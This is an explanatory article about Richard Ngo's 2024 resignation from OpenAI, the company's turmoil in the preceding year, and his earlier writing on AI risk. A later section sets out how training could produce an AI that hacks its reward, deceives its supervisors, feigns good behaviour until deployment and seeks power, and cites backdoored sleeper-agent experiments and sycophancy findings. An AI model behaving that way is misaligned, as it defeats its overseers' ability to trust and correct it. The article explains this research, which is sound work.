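# Richard Ngo's November 2024 farewell message to OpenAI

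## Who was Richard Ngo at OpenAI, and what had happened there before he left?

In November 2024 Richard Ngo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, told his colleagues he was leaving. He said this was partly because unanswered questions about the previous twelve months had made it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world in the long term. The message, which he also posted on X, drew notice because Ngo was an influential voice in AI safety and because, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, many safety-minded staff had already left.

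### Career before OpenAI

Ngo grew up between New Zealand and Vietnam and became interested in AI in high school, mostly through reading about it online. He took a degree in computer science and philosophy at Oxford and a master's in machine learning at Cambridge, and he has moved between the two subjects since. The physicist Steve Hsu (2026) asked him about this history in *Dreamers and Doomers*, a 9 April 2026 episode of the podcast Manifold.

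His first job in the field was as a research engineer on the AGI safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. According to The Org, a third-party site that compiles staff profiles, he held the job from October 2018 to September 2020. Much of his work was alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. With Jan Leike, who later ran alignment at OpenAI, Ngo worked on an early form of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model to produce the outputs that human raters prefer. RLHF later became a standard part of building chatbots, but at the time researchers mostly tried it on toy problems, such as simulated robots hopping or navigating mazes. Ngo told Hsu that DeepMind did strikingly little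 with language because its leaders believed that intelligence needed experience of acting in an environment.

Ngo quit DeepMind before he had an offer from OpenAI. He spent a year at Cambridge on a PhD in the philosophy of machine learning, a subject that by his account barely existed. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for The 80,000 Hours Podcast in late 2022, says the PhD was about the analogy between the development of AI and the evolution of human intelligence. Ngo was drawn to philosophy because he had found at DeepMind that people in the field were more confused about basic matters than he had expected. They disagreed about what AGI meant and what the arguments about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) were based on. In 2021 he dropped the PhD and joined OpenAI.

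### The job at OpenAI

Ngo now says he was OpenAI's in-house futurist. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had employed a futurist before, wanted another, and contacted Ngo on Facebook. The two met fairly regularly while Ngo worked there, and Ngo doubts the role would have existed without Altman's personal interest in it. He faced little of the usual pressure to produce a particular kind of research. He told Hsu that DeepMind would hardly have made room for such an unusual role, partly because it cared more about academic credentials.

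Descriptions from his years at the company sound more conventional. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan (2022) introduced him as a researcher on AI governance and forecasting. AI governance is the study and design of rules, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use AI. Later that year, Ngo told Wiblin that the governance team was trying to work out what regulation of advanced AI might look like, and in particular how to get companies and countries to cooperate so that nobody cut corners to get ahead.

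Much of this depended on technical details. If several countries agreed on standards for AI development, they would need to know what they could measure, how to enforce the agreement, and whether anyone could verify from the chips what a developer was training. Ngo was hopeful about the largest training runs, which already cost millions of dollars and are hard to hide, though he expected better algorithms and hardware to keep lowering the cost of building a model of any given ability. He spent the rest of his time trying to understand the alignment problem better and explaining it to other machine learning researchers. He was doing little coding by then.

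The two descriptions are broadly compatible. "Futurist" describes what Altman wanted from him, and he worked on the governance team. Both roles involved forecasting, and Hsu describes him as a member of the governance team who focused on forecasting the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. According to Transformer, his boss was Miles Brundage, the company's senior adviser for AGI readiness. Ngo therefore had access to the chief executive that probably few researchers at his level had, and he still left with questions he could not answer.

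### The mission and the nonprofit

Ngo and Brundage had joined a company whose stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work," as quoted in Obsolete's *End of an Era*. According to Sharon Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, OpenAI also pledged in its charter to avoid uses of AGI that harm humanity or concentrate power, to put safety research first, and to stay out of a race that could lead developers to cut corners.

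OpenAI's legal structure was meant to support this. It started in late 2015 as a nonprofit "with a mission to make AGI go well", as its co-founder Greg Brockman put it. Ngo's farewell used the same phrase. The blogger Zvi's *OpenAI* reproduces Brockman's recollection that the founders had no credible plan for this and soon realised that the supercomputers they needed would cost far more than donors would give. In 2019 they created a capped-profit partnership, which could take investors' money but limited their returns. NBC San Diego explains that the original nonprofit kept control of it.

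Brundage was uneasy about the change at the time because the nonprofit status was part of what had attracted him, but he accepted it after looking at the safeguards and seeing how many colleagues had raised the same worry. Five years later, the safeguards looked weaker. In October 2024, shortly before Ngo left, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and Obsolete cites reports that the company could keep the money only if it became a for-profit public benefit corporation.

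### November 2023 to October 2024

Ngo's message refers to "the events of the last twelve months". Neither Transformer nor the trade news site DatacenterDynamics, which quoted other parts of the message, reports which events he meant. Those twelve months run almost exactly from a crisis at the company to the break-up of his manager's team.

In November 2023, the nonprofit board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and removed Brockman as its chairman. Over 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return, and Brundage was among the first to sign. Altman returned within days. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to fire him but then reversed himself under pressure.

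In *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, the programmer Simon Willison thought that reporting by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel strongly supported the theory that the firing grew out of deep disagreement inside the company over commercial speed versus cautious, safety-minded research. The board itself gave a different reason, a lack of candour. The nonprofit had used its strongest power over the company, but the firing was reversed. At least one person who signed the letter told Obsolete that they changed their mind once more information came out.

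In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned a day after the release of the model GPT-4o. They had led the Superalignment team, which was meant to find, within four years, ways to control AI systems more capable than people. In July 2023, OpenAI had promised the effort 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune later reported that the team never got it.

Sutskever left politely, saying he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Leike at first posted only that he had resigned, then explained that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities for quite some time. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for computing power. He wrote that over the years, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." This was unusually specific for a departing executive,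 and Leike was the person best placed to know what the team had received. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, noted that on the same day Bloomberg reported the end of the Superalignment team, whose work OpenAI was folding into its wider research.

A second story broke almost immediately, about the papers OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. These included a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company. In a passage that Willison reposted, Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who saw the document, wrote that the ban lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement broke it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all the equity they had earned, probably worth millions of dollars. The practice went back to at least 2019. It came to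 light because Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April, refused to sign and later talked to Piper. According to Zvi, Kokotajlo gave up equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman apologised, said he "did not know this was happening", and promised to fix the paperwork. For some days OpenAI offered no remedy other than contacting him privately. Later in May it told former staff that it was releasing them from the clause.

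The apology did not settle what Altman had known. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a forum post updated as the news came in, called his ignorance surprising and pointed out that whether OpenAI had ever taken anyone's equity mattered less than whether it had threatened to. In an April 2025 court declaration, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had since moved to its rival Anthropic, accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about the extent of his knowledge and involvement. OpenAI did not respond directly to that allegation, according to Goldman. The declaration accompanied a brief that twelve former employees, including Ngo, asked to file in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The judge denied the request.

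Ngo told Hsu he remembered staff arguing about the agreements at the time. He said some thought such terms were fairly normal for a hedge fund, while others answered that OpenAI was not trying to be a hedge fund and had set itself a much higher standard. The dispute mattered for Ngo's work on governance, because outsiders who want to know whether an AI company is behaving responsibly depend a good deal on what former employees are free to tell them.

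In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that only about 16 of about 30 employees who had worked on AGI safety remained. That is a loss of about 14, or nearly half, though Obsolete later repeated it as "more than half". The estimate is one former employee's count, and it depends on whom he classed as working on AGI safety rather than the safety of existing products. Some members of the old Superalignment team had moved to other teams and were still doing similar work.

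Kokotajlo did not think the departures were coordinated. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said. He could not speak for everyone, but suspected that many shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a chilling effect on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks. His own doubts had begun before the board crisis, and the removal of three safety-focused board members afterwards "sort of sealed the deal". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". OpenAI had set up a safety and security committee in May and added Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board in August.

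In September the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, also left, along with two senior research managers. None of the three worked mainly on safety, so their exits are weaker evidence of a dispute about it. Meanwhile, the company grew by nearly 1,000 people in a year, to about 1,700.

In **October 2024**, Brundage resigned after more than six years. He had led the Policy Research team and then AGI Readiness, which advised on whether OpenAI and the outside world could cope with increasingly powerful AI. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he wanted to publish more freely than the company's review of staff research allowed, that he wanted to be less biased and to be seen that way, and that he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought they needed to do. He also wrote that no leading AI company, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and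 that the rest of the world was no better prepared. He added that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial, and he encouraged people to go on working there.

Obsolete suggested that the timing of Brundage's departure might be related to the planned for-profit restructuring. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, pointed out that the company had been narrowing Brundage's job as it hired more senior policy staff, and wondered whether losing the economic research group had finally prompted him to leave. Brundage gave neither as a reason in his post, and he thanked Altman for comments on a draft.

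The AGI Readiness team closed when Brundage left. Its economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, and its other members joined various teams. Brundage handed some projects to Josh Achiam, who was building a new Mission Alignment team and whom Altman later made his next futurist. Transformer reported that Brundage was Ngo's boss. If so, the closure probably unsettled Ngo's place in the company too. Lilian Weng, the vice president of research and safety, announced her resignation in early November, and Ngo posted his message the following week.

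## What did the message say, and why did he leave?

Ngo resigned on Wednesday 13 November 2024, a date inferred from press reports. He posted the message on OpenAI's internal Slack, told colleagues he would finish that Friday, and shared a screenshot on X. Transformer reported that he resigned on a Wednesday, and DatacenterDynamics put his exit three weeks after Brundage's, which Fortune (2024) said was announced on Wednesday 23 October.

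On X, Ngo added that nothing in the message was very surprising, but that people should take it more literally than most messages of its kind because he had tried to include only things he straightforwardly believed. Farewell notes at technology companies are usually so polite that readers look for hints, and Ngo seems to have wanted to prevent that. He did not say that the message was complete, however. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the alignment field, noticed this and replied that he hoped Ngo would someday be free to say all the things he believed.

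### The reasons he gave

Ngo began by saying that he had worked under Brundage for three years and that the aftermath of Brundage's departure felt like a natural time for him to move on too. This mostly explains the timing. His manager had gone and the team around him had broken up, so if he was already thinking of leaving, he had less reason to stay.

He then wrote that there was "no single main driver" of his decision to leave. He added that unanswered questions had made it harder to trust that his work would do good, a sentence that most of the coverage highlighted. He did not list the questions or name the events behind them.

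Ngo expressed doubt about the effects of his own work. A governance researcher produces forecasts and proposed rules mostly for other people to use, so whether they help depends on what the company's leaders do with them. Ngo could have thought well of his research and his colleagues and still doubted that the research would benefit anyone, if he could not work out what the leaders had done over the past year or why. This is an inference, but it explains why he framed his doubt in terms of trust.

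Ngo also said he was leaving because he felt drawn to work on several research directions more publicly and with a wider range of collaborators. Brundage had given much the same reason three weeks earlier. Ngo did not present this as a complaint about OpenAI, where he said he had a great deal of intellectual freedom, but that freedom did not necessarily let him develop his ideas in public.

Ngo planned to do mostly independent research on AI governance and theoretical alignment for a few months and see where it led. DatacenterDynamics quoted him as saying he was "not immediately looking for other work". On X he invited people with broad perspectives on either subject to get in touch, and listed the days he would be in Washington, New York and San Francisco.

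By 2026 he was hoping to stay independent indefinitely. He told Hsu that research institutions constrain people even when the pressure is subtle. His example was tenured professors, who can in theory study anything but end up on the same topics as before they got tenure. He wanted enough distance from that pressure to "think the unpublishable thoughts for long enough" that they led to publishable ones. This suggests that he didn't cite research just to be polite, although after more than a year of independence he may have valued it more than he did when he left.

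### "Making AGI" and making it "go well"

Ngo wrote in the message that he had "really enjoyed" his time at OpenAI, "despite all the ups and downs". He said he had worked on forecasting, governance, threat modelling (working out how AI could cause serious harm) and the model specification (OpenAI's document on how its models should behave). He described his colleagues as exceptional people who were constantly making history.

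He then wrote that it was hard to convey to newer staff how "insanely ambitious" OpenAI had been in setting itself the mission of making AGI go well. More than half of the staff had probably arrived after the board crisis.

Ngo split the mission into two parts. The "making AGI" part seemed "well on track", but he and others had gradually realised how much harder it was to contribute "in a robustly positive way" to the "go well" part, especially when it came to preventing existential risks. He was saying that it is hard to do something that helps across the many ways the future might turn out and does not backfire if your forecast is wrong. Transformer omitted "in a robustly positive way" when it quoted this passage, which reduced his point to the claim that it is hard to help.

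He gave Hsu an example of this in 2026. People in AI safety often use biological weapons to explain the risks to outsiders, because the danger is easy to grasp. Someone who worries mainly about terrorists with bioweapons probably wants to concentrate power so that somebody can stop them. But if the main worry is an AI system taking over, concentrating power may be the worst thing to do, because it leaves everything in one place for the system to seize.

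In the same interview, Ngo said that each new AGI company took AGI more seriously than the one before and claimed to care more about safety. By many measures the claims were true. OpenAI put more effort into safety per employee than DeepMind did, and maybe more in total, and Anthropic put in more than OpenAI. But taking AGI seriously also made each company better at building it, which Ngo called "a rough trap to be in".

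If he is right, somebody who joins a safety-minded company to reduce the risk may be strengthening one of the organisations bringing it closer. It is less clear how far this applies to Ngo himself. He did little coding at OpenAI and worked on governance, so his direct contribution to capabilities research (work that makes AI systems able to do more) was probably small. He also made the argument 17 months after he left, so it is good evidence of what he thinks now but weaker evidence of why he left, although the "go well" passage suggests he was already thinking along these lines in 2024.

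Ngo wrote that the difficulty arose partly because making strategy about the future is inherently hard, and partly because a prospect as vast as AGI "can easily amplify people's biases, rationalizations, and tribalism", including his own.

His conversation with Hsu gives some idea of what he had in mind. He said that people deciding what to believe about AGI ask whether the belief would make them a doomer or a dreamer, normal or weird, and that much of the change in his own thinking had come from caring less about this. He also described people he often meets in San Francisco who were independent enough to ignore everyone who told them AGI was crazy, but who have no idea of their own about where they want to go, so they choose some metric and "optimize the hell out of that". He was talking about the local culture rather than OpenAI in particular.

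Ngo ended by saying he expected the stakes to keep rising and hoped his colleagues would handle their part with "integrity, thoughtfulness, and clarity around when and how decisions actually serve the mission." He probably wouldn't have written "actually" if he thought decisions always obviously served the mission. This is about as close as the message comes to criticising how OpenAI made decisions, and he didn't say which decisions he meant.

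### How people read it

Transformer called the departure "particularly symbolic", partly because Ngo had taken up AI safety well before most people now in the field and had co-written "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective". The article noted that the message was "not entirely negative" and that his concerns were not his only reason for leaving. But it put him at the end of a list of a dozen safety-minded people who had left, which is probably what most readers remembered.

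DatacenterDynamics instead listed him mostly with founders and executives, including the co-founder John Schulman, who had gone to Anthropic. It presented the departures as following from Altman's firing and his push towards a for-profit business. Both lists are accurate, but they give little information about why people left. Ngo's reasons overlap with those of the safety researchers and also with those of anybody who leaves a large company to work independently.

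Neither outlet carried a comment from OpenAI, and the company does not seem to have answered him publicly. Ngo had given it little to rebut, because he said that he had questions, whereas Leike had accused the company in May of putting products ahead of safety.

### Distrust of leaders, or of safety policies?

In early 2025, people on a forum popular with AI safety researchers argued about how to classify departures like Ngo's. One participant thought very few safety researchers, perhaps one or two, had quit a leading AI company to protest against poor safety policies. Another answered that about six people, including Ngo and Brundage, had used their departures from OpenAI to call out its reckless attitude to risk. The first replied that neither man had given safety policies as a reason, and that people left because they expected to be more effective elsewhere, sometimes because they no longer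 trusted the company to behave responsibly. The second conceded the point about Brundage's original statement but read Ngo's message very differently.

Somebody who had left OpenAI then joined in, probably Ngo himself, since the argument had just turned to how to read his message. The writer said that the untrustworthiness of OpenAI's leadership had been a significant factor in the decision to leave, but that bad safety policies, which the others had conflated with it, had not.

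Ngo went on to explain why policies mattered less. He thought it was hard to know which safety policies a company should adopt now, and that many of those safety advocates had pushed for, himself included, were mostly "kayfabe", a wrestling term for a staged performance that everyone treats as real. Such policies can show that a company is willing to make sacrifices, but they may not make anything safer. He did want OpenAI to adopt a few policies at once, most clearly better security. But if he had been leaving over security, he would first have tried harder to find out what measures the company had and raised specific objections internally, which he had not done.

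That last point is the most convincing part of the reply because it appeals to behaviour, and people can be wrong about their own motives. The writer argued that somebody with a policy grievance would have acted differently in the months before leaving. If the writer was Ngo, the point also closely fits the farewell message, which mentions trust and makes no policy demand.

The disagreement was partly about words. The writer accepted that someone could reasonably call a rule against non-disparagement agreements a safety policy, but considered it a matter of company governance. One of the others then said they had meant "safety policies" in the broader sense. Ngo's exit counts as a kind of safety protest under that definition, but not under the narrower one, which covers things like testing and security. The difference matters in practice because a company can fix a bad policy, but a better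 policy does little for employees who doubt that the leadership will stick to it.

Others who left OpenAI around the same time gave varied reasons. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage on policy, left at the end of November 2024. She wrote that after Brundage left and the AGI Readiness team ended, she could pursue safe and beneficial AGI more effectively from outside. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left. He said the pace of AI development frightened him and called the race to AGI a very risky gamble. Campbell's reasons are close to the opening of Ngo's message, which contains nothing as direct as Adler's criticism of the whole industry.

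### What he thinks of Sam Altman

Ngo has since been more open about the leadership. Hsu did not ask him why he had left, but did ask about Altman, whom he first defended. Hsu had known Altman for a long time, and Altman had been an early investor in one of his startups. Hsu had always found him "a pretty straight talker" and did not think Altman was directly lying about anything, but allowed that he could be wrong. He also argued that Altman was presumably interested in the consequences of what he was building, because he had employed Ngo as a futurist.

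Ngo replied that Altman has "a very earnest mode" and "a Machiavellian mode", and is so good at both that the switch surprises and sometimes shocks people. He thought it was hard to explain what happened at OpenAI without the earnestness, which he did not dismiss as an act. In his view, people who see Altman being sincere come to expect it, so they are more shocked when he turns out not to be sincere all the time.

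Ngo added that he was not alluding to anything private, and that anyone could see this in how OpenAI's public dramas had played out. So the remark should not count as an insider's disclosure, even though he used to meet Altman regularly. It may still help to explain the unanswered questions. If staff cannot tell when a leader is being candid and when he is manoeuvring, his explanations will not settle much for them.

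Hsu liked the description but drew a different lesson from it. In his experience as a senior university administrator and founder of several companies, nobody survives at the top of an organisation, or even does right by its staff, without sometimes being Machiavellian. He thought this was true even of a leader with purely altruistic goals. He was not justifying any particular thing Altman had done.

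Ngo thought this "somewhat true", and said he had struggled with whether the head of an AGI company need only be about as ethical as the median chief executive, or whether people should expect much more. He leaned towards expecting much more, arguing that these executives see themselves as trying to gain an extremely large amount of power, so it is reasonable to hold them to correspondingly high standards.

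Ngo himself raised the objection that many people take the talk of world-changing technology for hype, though he suspected that fewer believed this every year. (If it were hype, that would still count against the executives' honesty.) He also admitted that there is no good group to compare the executives with. The closest he could find were wartime generals and political leaders who knowingly take on a very large responsibility. Hsu suggested the American president, who is followed by an officer carrying the means to launch nuclear weapons. Ngo thought the president's burden was probably a bit heavier than Altman's.

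Hsu was talking about what a leader has to do to keep the job, while Ngo was talking about what everyone else should demand of that leader. Both could be right, but then the people most likely to end up running AGI companies would be those who fall short of Ngo's standard.

Ngo also suggested a more practical reason for these executives to be trustworthy. He expects AI companies to start caring what their systems think of them. A chief executive with a good reputation could make deals that the systems believed he would keep, and they might then do research for him willingly instead of undercutting him. This is speculative, but if Ngo is right, honesty would be an advantage in the race, whereas Hsu treats it as something leaders must sometimes give up.

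Later in the recording, another interviewer asked which head of an AI company Ngo would choose to win. He picked Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, saying that Hassabis was there first and is in some sense "the most normal person out of all the AI lab leaders". Hassabis seems to him less single-minded than the others and less guided by a plan, which Ngo sees as a good quality in someone competing for power. He also said that Elon Musk would probably have done better to do nothing about AI than to help found OpenAI. That criticism goes well beyond the farewell message, in which he praised the ambition of the company's original mission and questioned only whether people could still help fulfil it.

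The dispute over OpenAI's structure continued after he left, and he took a side by joining the former employees' brief in Musk's lawsuit. In October 2025 the company completed its restructuring, which made the business a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal control of it and took a stake of about 26%. But the nonprofit already had that control when its board fired Altman and failed to keep him out, so the arrangement does little to reassure someone who doubts the people in charge.

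## What had he argued about AI risk before he left?

The farewell message, as reported in the press, cited none of Ngo's own writing, so any link between his resignation and his published arguments is an inference from shared ideas and dates. But Ngo had been publishing on AI risk since 2020, and he gave a talk about very similar worries shortly before he resigned.

### The "second species" argument

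In September 2020, the month he left DeepMind, Ngo published *AGI safety from first principles*, a report of about 15,000 words on why AGI might threaten humanity's existence. He was dissatisfied with the existing arguments because the older ones did not fit modern machine learning well and the newer ones were short and scattered. He meant to summarise other people's views but ended up mostly setting out his own.

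Ngo started from the idea that people control the Earth because their intelligence lets them run complex societies and use advanced technology. If AIs become better than people at these things and don't want to obey them, humanity could end up as the second most powerful "species". In *AGI safety from first principles*, he broke the argument into four premises. He thought there was a significant chance that all four would come true unless people made a concerted effort to prevent it.

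1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than they are, meaning much better at using general mental skills to understand the world. Ngo expected interactions between many AIs to matter a lot here, because AIs can copy themselves, learn from each other and improve their own design.
2. These AIs will act autonomously and pursue large-scale goals. Many training environments reward goal-directed behaviour, and a goal that an AI learns on small tasks will sometimes carry over to bigger ones.
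3. Their goals will conflict with ours by default, because human desires are complicated and developers' tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.
4. The AIs will gain control of humanity's future. This depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what the systems are doing, how tightly developers constrain them, and how well people cooperate politically and economically.

Ngo was most confident that people would build such intelligent AIs, and least confident that the AIs would be autonomous agents with large-scale goals. He gave no probabilities. But each premise assumes the ones before it, so someone who gave each premise an 80% chance would give the whole argument only about 41%.

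He also worried that he had relied too much on treating AIs like people. He defended this by arguing that humans succeeded because of their relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as their intelligence. Predicting what AGI will do therefore requires thinking about its motivations, and humans are the best example available.

Ngo did not think the case for action needed certainty. He borrowed an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagined a message from space saying that aliens would land within a century. Even if people doubted the message, or doubted that the aliens were hostile, they should put a lot of effort into preparing. But Ngo warned against extending this reasoning to very small probabilities. If the chance of catastrophe really were much less than 1%, he thought there would probably be some basic confusion in the arguments to clear up first.

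In 2020, he was more sceptical of arguments about harms that come from changes in society rather than from AIs with bad goals. One of his examples was AI centralising economic power. In the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles*, he wrote that he was inclined to give these arguments little credence until people had explored them much more thoroughly. In 2024, concentration of power was one of his main concerns.

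### How training could produce a deceptive AI

The 2020 report was about AI in general. Two years later, Ngo tried to explain how the same problem could arise from the methods companies were using. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann imagine a developer who trains a very large neural network on huge amounts of data, then uses RLHF to improve it at a wide range of computer tasks. They argue that the result could be an AGI that deceives its supervisors and seeks power.

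In a comment that appears in Marginal Revolution's *From the comments, on AI safety* (2023), Ngo said he wanted to establish misaligned, power-seeking AGI as "a credible scientific hypothesis". He agreed with critics that alignment researchers had not tried hard enough to set out their arguments in formal papers, and said he knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case for AI risk.

The argument begins with reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. In one experiment, researchers used human feedback to train an AI to grab a ball with a claw. It learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, and the human raters rewarded it because it looked as if it was grasping the ball.

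Cheating becomes harder to catch if a model has what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls situational awareness, the ability to apply its general knowledge to its own position, including how its developers are training it and what they are likely to check. Such a model could behave well except where it expected nobody to notice it cheating. Punishing it whenever it got caught might just teach it to cheat more subtly.

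In a later version of the paper, Ngo and colleagues reported that GPT-4 answered 85% of a set of hard questions about topics such as its architecture and training. It also identified with 100% accuracy which news articles were too recent to be in its original training data. Abilities like these would be necessary for a model to be deceptive, but not sufficient.

The next step is about goals. In a simple game, an agent earned rewards for opening boxes, and each box required a key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key made sense. When researchers tested the agent with more keys than boxes, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. It still played competently but pursued the wrong goal, and better planning would only have helped it collect useless keys faster.

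Ngo and his co-authors expected models to learn the goals that were most consistently correlated with reward. If human raters hold false beliefs, a model will score better by saying what they find convincing than by telling the truth. If many tasks require money or other resources, acquiring them may become a goal in itself. A model might also learn to pursue a high recorded score rather than success at the task. It could learn good goals as well, such as honesty, but a very capable model that also had the goal of making money would look for plans that met its own definition of honesty but not ours.

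The last step is power-seeking. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to survive because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead." It usually has a reason to gain resources and influence too. An AI with long-term goals would also have reason to earn high rewards during training, even if it cared about something else. High rewards would make people more likely to trust and deploy it, and would make training less likely to change its goals, because training reinforces whatever earns a high reward. The AI would then look well behaved until it could tell that training was over.

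Researchers have since tested parts of this. The later version of the paper cites work in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues taught models to behave well in training and badly once the date suggested that they were in deployment. The bad behaviour often survived safety training in the largest models. But the researchers had introduced it deliberately, so this doesn't show that it would arise by itself. The later version also cites studies by Perez and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues, which support the claims about reward more than the claims about power. They found that large language models trained with RLHF tend to match their answers to a supervisor's stated views, whether or not these are true.

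Ngo expected many details to be wrong. He told Wiblin in 2022 that the most reassuring argument was that most specific arguments about the future turn out to be wrong. He also took some comfort from how well language models answered questions without seeming to pursue goals of their own. People might be able to use them for safety research before anyone built capable agents. But he suspected that the gap between these models and agents would close, and companies now sell models that carry out long tasks by themselves.

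### Why he thought OpenAI was a good place to work

The reasons Ngo gave in 2022 for joining OpenAI were mostly practical, though by 2026 he regretted how much he had deferred to the company. His PhD gave him time and freedom, but he had lost access to the biggest models and no longer heard the discussions inside the leading labs. He told Wiblin that finishing the PhD would have been reasonable, but that OpenAI's offer was "significantly better for me personally".

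He saw himself as a bridge between people who worked on different parts of the problem. He would ask governance researchers what they needed, such as a way to enforce a treaty. Then he would use his technical background to suggest what might be possible and hand the idea to specialists. He was also "pretty optimistic" that humanity could solve a problem once somebody had laid it out clearly. That optimism is a good reason to work at a leading lab if the main obstacle is that people don't understand the problem.

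In the same interview, Ngo said people tended to overestimate how much the leaders of top AI labs, rather than the researchers, set the priorities. If he was right, a thoughtful researcher could hope to have some influence whatever the leaders wanted. The board crisis a year later showed that OpenAI's staff had a lot of power, but they used it to bring Altman back. By the time Ngo left, he seems to have thought the leaders mattered more than his remark suggests.

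Ngo also valued technical expertise in the safety community as a whole. In a comment on the debate about pausing AI, he described two ways the community might develop. In one, it would know more than anyone else about the most advanced systems, and the smartest young researchers would go there "to nerd out about the models".

Staying close to people who were building AGI had an obvious drawback. Some of Ngo's critics came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good through evidence and reasoning and was an early source of money and staff for AI safety. One of them, agrippa, summarised Ngo's view in *agrippa's shortform*: one extra safety researcher was worth tolerating or enabling five capabilities researchers. This is a critic's paraphrase, so Ngo may have put it more carefully. Agrippa was uneasy that people treated capabilities research as an ordinary, respectable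 job, but did not reject the trade-off itself.

### What changed in 2024

In 2024 Ngo began to write more about the people trying to make AI safe. He later said that the OpenAI board crisis was the biggest thing that "shook me out of complacency" and made him think about society and politics, with Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter probably second. He added that he had written about the crisis implicitly in a July 2024 post. These remarks are the clearest link between his writing and the "last twelve months" of the farewell message, although he made them after leaving and wasn't explaining his resignation. In November he still had unanswered questions about what had happened, but by the time of these remarks he had "a pretty clear story".

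In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) argued that the AI safety community was "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tended to act in ways that significantly increased its power, whether or not anyone in it was selfish. It raised a lot of money, sought influence in governments and companies, and favoured people who worried about AI risk when giving out jobs and grants. He accepted that getting anything done takes some power, but thought AI safety went further than most advocacy movements because its members cared a great deal about results, felt that time was short, and often believed the rest of the world would act too late.

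The reasoning is close to that of his 2022 paper. An AI with an ambitious goal has a reason to gain power, and so does a movement with one. But the world is good at resisting such movements. People often can't tell whether somebody's stated motives are sincere, so they look at who would gain power from a proposal and push back even if the arguments for it are good. Ngo's examples included criticism of billionaire philanthropy and the rise of a movement for faster, open-source AI development. He expected the struggle to get harder as more people realised how valuable control over AI was, because some of them would be extremely good at winning power struggles.

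In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, he recommended work that the public would see as legitimate, such as informing people and preventing anyone from gaining too much power. He also wanted the AI safety community to care less about whether decision-makers already worried about AI and more about whether they were competent. In a later addition, he said the most important practical point might be to stop thinking it was your job to "ensure" that things go well. He argued that people who think this way try to control others, and when others resist, they become more worried and seek even more control.

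Readers noticed that Ngo worked at OpenAI. One commenter wanted him to acknowledge that his employer was seeking more power than any group in history, and another pointed out that OpenAI would probably benefit if the safety community had less influence. The post says that AGI companies are strongly power-seeking too, but Ngo assumed people already knew this and had allowed for it. That answer is rather thin, because a movement that gives up influence while the companies keep theirs may leave the companies with more.

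A later reviewer on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, accepted the post's facts but thought it had little practical value. The reviewer thought American politics will polarise almost any issue that gets enough attention, even if AI safety advocates behave more cooperatively. Advocates need attention to get laws passed, so they have to accept some polarisation. Ngo's advice may still reduce it, but the reviewer is right that the post says little about this trade-off.

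### Can anyone tell which research helps?

A month later, Ngo questioned the distinction between alignment and capabilities research in *Defining alignment research* (2024). He thought it made sense to ask how capable an AI was and whether its goals matched ours, but much less sense to sort research projects this way. RLHF, which he had worked on at DeepMind, makes language models more obedient but also better at carrying out tasks. Methods for reading a model's internal workings could help people catch bad behaviour and also get more capable behaviour out of the model.

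Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Those who think alignment is extremely hard, such as Yudkowsky, tend to see most existing work as useless or harmful, while researchers closer to mainstream machine learning approve of much more of it. Ngo thought most machine learning research was neither alignment nor capabilities work, because it improved performance only on narrow tasks.

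In *Defining alignment research*, he suggested judging research by two other features: whether it dealt with a model's worst behaviour, which may be very rare, rather than its average performance, and whether it tried to understand the model's inner workings. He compared machine learning with the psychology of the 1950s, when many psychologists studied only behaviour and thought mental states were beyond science. By his criteria, the central examples included making models bigger for capabilities research and, for alignment research, agent foundations, the theoretical study of goals, beliefs and agency in any intelligent system.

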